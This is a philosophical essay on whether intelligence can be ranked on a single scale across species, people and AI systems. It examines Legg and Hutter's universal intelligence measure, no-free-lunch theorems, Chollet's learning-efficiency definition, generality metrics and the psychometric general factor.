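# Intelligence as a Matter of Degree and of Many Dimensions: Comparing Species, People and AI Systems

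## The question and the argument

People call dogs cleverer than sheep, rank one child above another, and argue about whether an AI system has passed the human level. These comparisons all assume that intelligence comes in degrees. Most also assume that everything being compared has some amount of the same thing, an assumption that psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about.

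Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow from the mountains of western North America, buries pine seeds in thousands of separate places each autumn and recovers many of them months later, largely from memory. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. A six-year-old child plays chess badly, but she can tell a story, guess why a friend is upset and learn a new card game in ten minutes. Most people would probably call the child the most intelligent of the three. It is harder to say what makes that answer right, because she is not the best of the three at everything. She comes first if we judge by breadth, or by the abilities people care about, but someone who cared only about memory for places would have to rank the bird first.

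One response is that the question has no definite answer until we specify the purpose of the comparison. On this view, intelligence comes in degrees but has several dimensions, and something can rank high on one and low on another. Which dimensions count depends on the setting. The older and more popular response is that the bird, the machine and the child can all be ranked on a single scale.

### The single-scale view

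In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe an assumption they think is false, which they call the linear model. It holds that every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on a single scale from less intelligent to more. "Single-scale view" is a less misleading name, because the assumption is about ranking, not how steadily anything improves.

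The picture is very old. In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle wrote of an "upward scale" from lifeless things through plants to animals, with no exact boundaries between the stages. His scale mostly tracks vitality and the power to move, though he does call some animals more intelligent than others. He was more careful about mental qualities than many of his successors, and his view of them was already close to a theory of several dimensions. He thought that some mental qualities differ between humans and animals only in amount, and that a man may have more of one while an animal has more of another. For other qualities, he thought the animal has only something analogous to what the man has.

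Medieval Christian and Islamic thinkers turned the scale into a chain running from God through angels, humans, animals and plants down to minerals. Higher links had all the attributes of the links below them, plus others. This strong assumption makes a single ranking possible, because if the higher being always has everything the lower one has, nobody needs to weigh one ability against another.

The ladder remained in use after the theory of evolution appeared. In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), George Romanes drew the growth of mind as a tree crossed by fifty levels, each representing a degree of elaboration. He placed columns beside the tree for mental faculties, groups of animals and the ages of a human infant, with each faculty at the level where he thought it first appeared. In the columns, as reproduced on Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* site, insects and spiders are at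 level 20, alongside a ten-week-old baby. Birds are at level 25, alongside an eight-month-old. Monkeys, cats and elephants are at level 27, where tool use first appears, and apes share level 28 with dogs and a fifteen-month-old.

Romanes knew that the drawing was rough. He thought any division of the mind into faculties was artificial, and he conceded that some of his heights might be wrong, though he was confident that later science would not change the main features. The nutcracker still poses a problem for the drawing. The table places it level with an eight-month-old baby, but no eight-month-old, and surely very few adults, could find thousands of buried seeds after a winter. A defender can reply that memory for places is one narrow ability and that level 25 describes the bird as a whole. But then the level is some kind of average over the bird's abilities, and the defender has to explain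 how to calculate it.

According to Dewey (2007), comparative psychologists kept ranking species from stupidest to brightest on what they called the phylogenetic scale until about the 1930s. The idea has had defenders since. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, argued for a modified ladder that keeps the idea that evolution brings improvement and treats complexity as the sign of that improvement.

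Writers on AI extended the line beyond humans. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right for minds that do not exist yet. The blogger Tim Urban drew a staircase instead. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes the passage in which he says that a machine only two steps above humans would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and one near the top would be to us as we are to ants. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more sober account of 2014, AI also rises from below the human baseline to match one human, then humanity combined, and then goes beyond it.

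The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, tried to put numbers on such a chart. He rated each entity by the processing power and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, with power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Several entries need two ratings. Deep Blue's special chips handled chess moves like a computer of 3 million MIPS, but its general-purpose power was only a thousand MIPS. Moravec thought a machine of 100 million MIPS could think like a person, but he rated a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation, the kind computers do, at under a millionth of one MIPS. The two human ratings differ by a factor of more than a hundred trillion, and which one to use depends on what the chart is meant to measure.

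### Order, distance and ratio

The single-scale view is a stronger or weaker claim depending on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only order, like the finishing places in a race. The runner in second place may have lost by a stride or by an hour. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, as weight does, so a ten-kilo sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilo one.

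Much of the disagreement over Yudkowsky's line is about distance. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right in the drawing, though neither he nor Yudkowsky doubted the order. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out Yudkowsky's view that by any objective measure, whether evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or performance on tasks, the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is immense and the gap from an average person to Einstein is trivial.

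That is less decisive than it looks. Neurons can be counted from zero, but the dispute is over whether equal numbers of extra neurons make equal steps in intelligence. Comparisons of task performance depend on which tasks are chosen. On a physics exam, the chimpanzee and the village idiot would both score about zero, and Einstein would score far above them, where Hofstadter wanted to place him. Yudkowsky's own measure is distance "in the space of brain designs", which is a good thing to study but may or may not correspond to how much anyone can do.

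Claims about ratios need more than a ranking. An IQ score shows where a person stands among others of the same age, with the average set at 100, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" have the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a linear ordering on its vertical axis. It also needs a scale that measures amounts, because a ranking can't show that intelligence has doubled. Exponential growth in computing power doesn't have this problem, because computing power has a unit and a zero.

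In its weakest form, the single-scale view is only that species, people and AI systems can be ranked by intelligence. This form is worth testing because if they can't be ranked, there are no meaningful distances or ratios between their levels of intelligence either.

### A working definition

Psychologists once asked two dozen prominent theorists to define intelligence and got two dozen somewhat different definitions. The definitions differ partly because people use the word for different purposes. The makers of the early IQ tests had to identify children with intellectual disabilities, and for that purpose it was reasonable to define intelligence as performance on a well-chosen test. AI researchers need a definition that doesn't assume a schoolchild is being tested. After collecting more than seventy definitions, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide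 range of environments. François Chollet, another AI researcher, puts more weight on how efficiently a system learns new skills. By his standard, a program given a lot of chess knowledge may show little intelligence even when it wins, because its programmers did most of the learning.

Intelligence here means the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, a working definition close to the one Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose. It applies to the nutcracker, Deep Blue and the child, and it leaves open whether any of them is conscious. Because it requires the use of information, it excludes mere strength. A nutcracker's heavy bill helps it open pine cones, but only its memory for where the seeds are counts towards its intelligence.

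This definition leaves open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, even though it refers to goals and environments in the plural. If the beings that did well at one goal always did well at all the others, a single number would describe each of them without losing information. Whether abilities go together in this way is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for people, animals and machines.

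### The five steps

A dimension is one respect in which a being can be more or less intelligent, such as spatial memory or verbal reasoning. A being's profile lists its standing on each dimension separately. A weighting is a choice of how much each dimension counts towards an overall score.

School marks show how these fit together. Suppose Ana gets 80 in the exam and 50 for coursework, while Ben gets 60 and 80. If the exam counts for 70 per cent of the total, Ana finishes ahead, 71 to 66. If it counts for 30 per cent, Ben finishes ahead, 74 to 59. The order flips at 60 per cent. The school has to choose the weight, because nothing about Ana or Ben settles what it should be. Cleo, with 85 in both, beats them whatever weight the school chooses. She dominates them, meaning that she is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

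The argument against the single-scale view then runs as follows.

1. Intelligence comes in degrees.
2. It has several dimensions, and these can come apart.
3. No weighting of the dimensions is right in every context, where a context is the setting or purpose that fixes which abilities matter and how much.
4. So "x is more intelligent than y" has a definite answer only if one of the two dominates the other or the context fixes the weights.
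5. The same holds for AI systems, both against humans and against each other.

A person can accept any of these and stop before the next, and the main opponents get off at different places.

Hardly anyone denies outright that intelligence comes in degrees, but some people have denied it for particular comparisons between species. Romanes reports that the followers of Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, held that the human mind differs in kind from all others. If they were right, "more intelligent" is the wrong phrase for the difference between a person and an ape. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail offers a stranger denial, the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in amount or in kind, which would make Romanes's fish, birds and dogs equally intelligent.

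A trait can vary by degree along a single dimension, as height does. Psychologists who stress the general factor, or g (a statistical variable that summarises what people's correlated test scores have in common), hold something similar about intelligence. They accept that vocabulary and mental rotation are different skills, but hold that such skills vary together closely enough for one number to capture most of what matters. That claim is about a population of people, and extending it to birds and chess machines takes a further argument. For species, the Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* describes the opposite view, that each species has an array of abilities fitted to its whole way of life rather than more or less of the human set.

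Legg and Hutter take a different view of the weights. Their formal definition of intelligence covers infinitely many environments and gives each a fixed weight, with simpler environments counting for more. Similarly, a decathlete can be good at some of the ten events and poor at others, but every meeting uses the same scoring table. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that intelligence has such a table. Chess was once treated as a stand-in for thinking, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how it lost that standing after Deep Blue won. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", which weights tasks by their economic value. This definition now has financial consequences, because since October 2025 OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has required an expert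 panel to verify any announcement by the company that it has achieved artificial general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that every overall weighting is arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than the third step requires. The step requires only that no weighting be right for every purpose, so a weighting could still be exactly right for some purpose, such as hiring a translator.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, which warns about superhuman AI, defines an AI as "smarter than human" if it would beat the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks. This definition allows top humans to stay ahead at a few tasks, and it specifies no particular context. If a machine beat every human at 999 tasks out of a thousand and lost only at a trivial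 one, few people would call the matter undecided. A defender of the fourth step probably has to loosen it to admit cases in which every weighting that anyone could seriously defend picks the same winner. The result then depends heavily on what counts as "fair", since somebody has to choose the tasks. The technology writer Kevin Kelly errs in the other direction when he treats "smarter than humans" as meaningless, which does not follow from any of the five steps.

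Someone could accept all this for animals but exempt AI, because engineers can keep adding whatever ability a machine lacks. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Such a machine would by definition dominate us, so it would rank above us under any weighting. The fourth step allows for that, so someone who believes in Good's machine need not reject the fifth. The remaining dispute is whether the profiles of actual AI systems look like Cleo's marks or like Ana's.

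## Definitions that make intelligence a matter of degree

The working definition of intelligence, using information to achieve goals, is not limited to any species or kind of body, so it should apply to everything from a thermostat to a physicist. It could still fail by covering so much that calling something intelligent is uninformative, or by covering the right things without specifying how much intelligence each has. In the second case, the claim that intelligence comes in degrees would have no content.

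### The lowest cases

A thermostat measures one temperature, compares it with one setting and switches the heating on or off. It uses information towards a goal, even if the goal is the owner's. But if someone holds a lit match under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes, because the device has no other way to measure the room's temperature and no other action it can take.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* does somewhat better. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of food with that of a few seconds ago, and it changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. A Venus flytrap normally closes only after two touches to its hairs within about twenty seconds, so a single raindrop doesn't set it off. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one large cell with no neurons. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues spread it through a maze with food at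 two points, and it tended to withdraw from the dead ends and leave a thick tube along the shortest route.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build bodies, places all such cases on a continuum with animals and people. He asks how well a system, whatever it is made of, reaches the same goal when its circumstances change. In one experiment, researchers in his laboratory displaced the eyes and mouths of tadpoles. The organs moved along routes they never take in normal development, and most of the animals still developed a roughly normal frog's face. To measure differences of degree, Levin has proposed the "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue. A bacterium's goals cover a tiny distance and a few minutes, while a person can work toward a result that will come on another continent after her death.

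A person can accept that intelligence is a continuum without accepting that it has a single scale. The light cone has two axes, so one being's goals can extend further in space while another's extend further in time. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) use Levin's ideas to build a scheme for testing AI systems. They treat intelligence as a space of many competencies and want to profile systems rather than rank them.

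A definition this wide may be too wide to distinguish one thing from another. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, raise this worry about a similar view, which counts any cognitive strategy that suits its environment as intelligent. Every species that has survived would then qualify, and the word would explain nothing. The worry has less force against a view with degrees. Everything on a kitchen table has mass, but "mass" is still a useful word because scales can show that a melon has more of it than a grape. A wide definition becomes empty only if it comes with no way to tell more from less, so Levin's continuum needs a way to measure degrees of intelligence.

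### A formula for every agent

The most ambitious proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. In their setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a player who can learn will notice if the coins are biased and change her guess. A wide range of games, puzzles and tests fits this pattern. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

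To get a single number, Legg and Hutter take every environment that a computer program could simulate, with the condition that the total reward in each never exceeds 1. They work out how much reward the agent can expect in each one, multiply that by a weight, and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over all the environments. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight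 of one eighth, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth.

The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and gets almost no reward elsewhere. A crude learner that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because nearly every environment has some regularity it can learn. An agent that also remembers its previous move scores higher still, and one that looks two steps ahead improves on that. Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward of a rest, so an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that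 Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It weights every possible environment by its simplicity and always chooses the action with the best expected outcome.

The formula gives the single-scale view strong support by showing that one scale can cover all possible minds, an idea critics sometimes treat as confused. It assigns every agent a number that, unlike an IQ score, doesn't depend on which other agents exist. Nobody can compute this number exactly, but that is a difficulty of measurement and doesn't make the quantity less definite. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as computable only asymptotically, which means roughly that a calculation can keep getting closer to the value without showing how close it is.

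Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the one to prefer. Shown the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10 comes next, although a polynomial that gives 58 also fits all four numbers. If simple environments count for more, agents that reason this way will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a ground for the formula. That objection seems right, because the razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and it takes a further argument to show how much success in each environment should count.

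The weights also have rather odd consequences. Suppose the shortest program for chess, including the opponent, is a thousand bits long, which is probably too low. The weight for chess then has 301 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Almost everything people use their intelligence for is at least as complicated as chess, so it would add practically nothing to anyone's score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a human might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. A defender could call that a discovery about humans, but it may equally be a sign that the weights measure something other than what most people mean by intelligence.

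### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its programming language, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, which is a general-purpose computer with its own language. The ranking can depend on which machine is chosen.

In an example with just two environments, agent A earns a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest program for environment 1 is 3 bits long and the shortest for environment 2 is 5 bits. A scores 2^(−3), or 0.125, and B scores 2^(−5), or about 0.031, so A is four times as intelligent as B. On another machine the two lengths are swapped, so B is four times as intelligent as A, even though neither agent has changed.

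The standard reply to worries of this kind is that any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of that program. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a string whose K is a million bits. Here, though, K is an exponent, and 100 extra bits divide a weight by about 10^30. A fixed difference also matters most for the shortest programs, which carry most of the total weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines, and they still listed objectivity among the measure's virtues.

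Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that for a suitable choice of machine, AIXI scores as close to zero as you like while another agent scores close to 1. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. If the machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that makes a different first move can score at least 0.999.

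Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. The machine they construct puts most of the weight on an environment where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

They also prove that if every computable environment counts as a dimension, no agent dominates any other. If two agents would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads up to that situation, then rewards one choice and punishes the other. No agent can therefore do the equivalent of what Cleo did when she beat Ana and Ben in both the exam and the coursework, because some environment rewards agents for being bad at exams. Every ranking across all these environments has to come from the weights.

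These results don't show that sensible machines disagree much. The rigged machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to pick out the natural machines by how briefly they simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine only moves the choice to the trusted machine. Keeping the machine simple doesn't rule out the rigged ones either, because the extra length of their descriptions depends mainly on the length of the favoured policy's description, and "do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be. The defender can still reasonably hope that all the machines anyone would actually choose agree when the gap between two agents is large.

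### Why equal weights rank nobody

Counting every problem equally would avoid the awkward choice of weights, but it is possible only for a finite set of problems. Legg and Hutter point out that equal weights across infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens in the finite case.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the earlier bowls, whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 possible rules for predicting. Each rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the 8 sequences, the error rate is therefore one half for every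 rule, whether it predicts that today's bowl will be like yesterday's, predicts the opposite, or predicts "tasty" every morning. This is because, whatever the earlier bowls were like, the next one is tasty in half of the sequences that are still possible and not tasty in the other half, so each guess is right exactly half the time.

David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, gives a more startling example of what they imply. Scientists usually choose between learning methods by testing them on data the methods haven't seen and keeping the one that does best. But keeping the one that does worst works just as well on average if all problems are weighted equally.

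Some critics have concluded from the No Free Lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them, because they don't weight environments equally. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. He uses equal weights as a tool for proving other results and doesn't recommend them. He adds that showing the real distribution is unequal doesn't establish which algorithm is better, unless one also knows how it is unequal. A defender of a single scale must therefore say which weights are right and why.

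Equal weighting isn't neutral either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that it amounts to assuming a world in which the past is no guide to the future and nobody can learn anything, so all learners tie. They insist that anyone who proposes equal weights should defend them like any other choice. The exact condition for a tie is also demanding. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all methods tie only if shuffling the answers of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. The sets of problems that people face in practice are unlikely to have that property.

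So the theorems are weaker evidence against a single scale than they first seem. In a world with regularities, agents that exploit them will beat agents that don't, and Wolpert himself finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would keep the worst method. A more modest result holds without any assumption of equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. A theory of several dimensions needs at least this much to be true.

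### Skill and the speed of learning it

While surveying older definitions, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns new things quickly, but an adult can do far more and makes fewer mistakes. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's reward over its whole run, so quick learning raises the score only by increasing that reward.

François Chollet makes learning the whole of the matter. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system has before it starts, such as instincts or built-in rules. Experience is what it gets to practise on. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. Leaving out the details, each task contributes

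value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over the tasks.

Suppose a person and a program reach the same standard at a new card game. The skill has a value of 1, the difficulty is 12 and each starts with priors of 2. The person needed 4 units of practice, so she scores 12 ÷ (2 + 4), or 2. The program needed 118 units, so it scores 12 ÷ (2 + 118), or 0.1. Someone who looked only at how well they play would call them equal. To the extent that evolution supplied the nutcracker's skill, it presumably scores lower on this measure, as Deep Blue does.

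Legg and Hutter had already rejected part of this approach. They considered it either superfluous or wrong for a definition of intelligence to mention limited computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller. They also accept that an absurdly large look-up table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it worked across enough environments. For Chollet, the table would be close to the opposite of intelligence, since it consists only of priors. Both definitions make intelligence a matter of degree, but they sometimes rank agents differently, so agreeing that intelligence comes in degrees does not yet give us a single scale.

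Chollet is unusually open about weights. His formula includes a term for the value people place on skill at each task, and he measures intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses coloured-grid puzzles that require only knowledge he thinks all humans share, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted. He thinks a human frame of reference is unavoidable. He may be right, but such a frame can be unfair to other species, including birds such as nutcrackers.

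### Capability and generality

People often call a being "more intelligent" if it can solve harder problems, but also if it can solve more kinds of problem. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate these two meanings in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They arrange problems by difficulty and plot an agent's success rate at each level. Capability is the area under that curve. Generality measures how close the curve is to a step, where the agent solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

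To calculate generality, they multiply the success rate at each level of difficulty by that difficulty and add up the results to get a total, M. If C is capability, the spread is √(2M − C²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. A rescaled version ranges from −1 to +1, with +1 for a perfect step. The table shows three invented agents on problems with difficulties from 0 to 4.

| Agent | Success on easy problems (0 to 2) | Success on hard problems (2 to 4) | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
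|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Upside-down | 0% | 100% | 2 | 2.83 | −1 |

All three agents have the same capability, and they would get the same mark on an ordinary test with equally many problems at each level. But Steady is the only one whose record you can use to predict which problems it will solve tomorrow.

An agent with uneven scores across tasks can be more general than one with even scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that each average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores about the same on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. Taking the difficulty of each item into account reverses that conclusion. The second agent failed those two tasks because they were hard, and it was reliable on everything easy. The first missed every item of one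 particular kind, including the easy ones.

They then applied the measure to people, other animals and machines. In a maze test taken by 496 people, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. About 13 per cent of the people did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. In a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 humans, because they solved some hard series of the right type and failed easy series of other types. On one benchmark of simple learning tasks, the machines were more general than the humans at a similar level of capability. Average rescaled generality ranged from 0.28 for rats remembering odours to 0.91 for a battery of tests given to humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. The AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores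 don't show how current systems would do.

If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one dominates the other, meaning that it solves every problem the other solves. If they are equally capable, they tie. A single scale would therefore be exactly right for a population of perfectly general agents, and the closer real agents come to perfect generality, the less a single number leaves out. This makes the dispute over a single scale one that evidence can settle, which most definitions of intelligence don't do.

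The drawback is that someone has to decide which problems are difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on this decision, and one of their own results shows it. They analysed 419 programs that sort flowers into species, applying two measures of difficulty to the same programs and flowers. When a flower counted as difficult because the flowers most like it belonged to other species, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When difficulty depended instead on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation was +0.11. The most capable program also changed, from a neural network to a much simpler statistical method.

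This is a technicality for flowers, but it is most of the dispute when comparing a nutcracker with a child, because finding a thousand buried seeds is easy for the bird and hopeless for the child.

### One capacity or many

Oldenburg and colleagues think disputes like these persist because AI researchers start from different conceptions of intelligence, often without saying so. In their terms, realists believe intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, with no common measure, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

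Desert ants are one test case. An ant returning to its nest keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on a featureless plain but would fail badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and humans use different means to solve the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer sees this as one problem.

Comparing intelligence requires only an agreed task, not a universal standard. The pluralists are right that the ant's method is not better or worse in general, but they go too far when they conclude that comparison is impossible. If two ants run home across the same plain, we can measure which one misses the nest by more, and we can test a rat and a robot in the same maze. Oldenburg and colleagues leave room for this, since the middle of their spectrum includes comparisons of the form "more intelligent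 at this task". In a definition that Legg and Hutter quote, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes intelligence as coming in "varying kinds and degrees".

Realists can fairly claim that the measures above refute the strongest form of pluralism, because they give numbers that apply to every agent. But realists can't claim that such a number describes the agent alone. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum already assume that success in one environment can be traded against success in another. Legg and Hutter argue for simplicity, but they give no comparable argument for their choice of reference machine. The capability measure counts every step of difficulty equally, and its result also depends on which kinds of problem are included at each step. These may be reasonable choices, but a defender of the single scale would need to show that every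 reasonable choice gives much the same ranking, and none of the definitions shows this.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidate definitions, including ones based on IQ, reward and learning efficiency. The comparison uses four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one: the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Chen favours defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. A forecaster who is always right about the rain but never takes an umbrella predicts better than a poor forecaster who stays dry, but benefits less. To rank them, we would again need to weight the two abilities.

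Carnap's own example also suggests a different outcome. Chen recounts that Carnap was trying to end a long quarrel over the definition of probability and decided that the parties had been talking about two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. No broader concept covered both. Something similar may be true of intelligence. Legg and Hutter measure how much an agent achieves, while Chollet measures how efficiently it learns, and an adult may well beat a child on one measure and lose on the other.

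## Whether abilities rise and fall together within a species

Whether one number is enough to describe an individual's intelligence is an empirical question. Answering it requires giving many different tests to many individuals and seeing whether those who do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and their results are the best evidence for the single-scale view.

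### The positive manifold

Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how children ranked in very different activities. For one group, 24 pupils at a village school, he collected rankings of their cleverness and common sense and tested how finely they could distinguish sensations such as musical pitches and weights. The average correlation between the rankings and the sensory tests was 0.38. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, 0 means no such relation, and a negative figure means that high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

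Later researchers kept finding that people who know a lot of words also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, at rotating shapes in their heads and at repeating strings of digits. This pattern is called the positive manifold. Across a population, scores on different mental tests correlate positively, though some pairs correlate much more strongly than others. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) reject the usual explanation, but they agree that the pattern is robust and doesn't depend on the exact choice of tasks.

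Across a whole population, abilities correlate positively, even though some people do develop one at the expense of another. The correlations could have been negative, since someone who spends every evening on chess has less time for languages.

### From test scores to a general factor

Suppose a large group of people takes ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. A statistician first rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The ten tests then have a total variance of 10. Principal component analysis, the simplest of the methods in use, finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that spreads people out the most, under the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests in this example are all alike, so they get equal weights. The variance of the weighted sum, known as its eigenvalue, is

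1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

Each of the ten tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 10. The first component has a variance of 3.7, which is 37 per cent of the total. Of that 3.7, 1 comes from a test's own variance and 2.7 from its correlations with the other nine. The first component would account for 10 per cent of the total if the tests were uncorrelated and 100 per cent if they were perfectly correlated.

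Factor analysis, Spearman's method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including luck on the day. In the example, a general factor, or g, accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading, which here is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55.

These percentages give little sense of how well one test can rank people. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two tests that correlate at r put a random pair of people in the same order with probability

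1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If two tests correlate at r = 0.3, they rank a random pair of individuals in the same order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The first principal component of ten such tests agrees with any one of them about 71 per cent of the time, because it averages out some of the peculiarities of single tests.

### A hierarchy of abilities

Mental tests form clusters because some correlate more strongly than others. Vocabulary scores, for example, correlate more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling and memory span. The middle layer has eight broad abilities, including visual perception and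 processing speed, and the top layer is the general factor.

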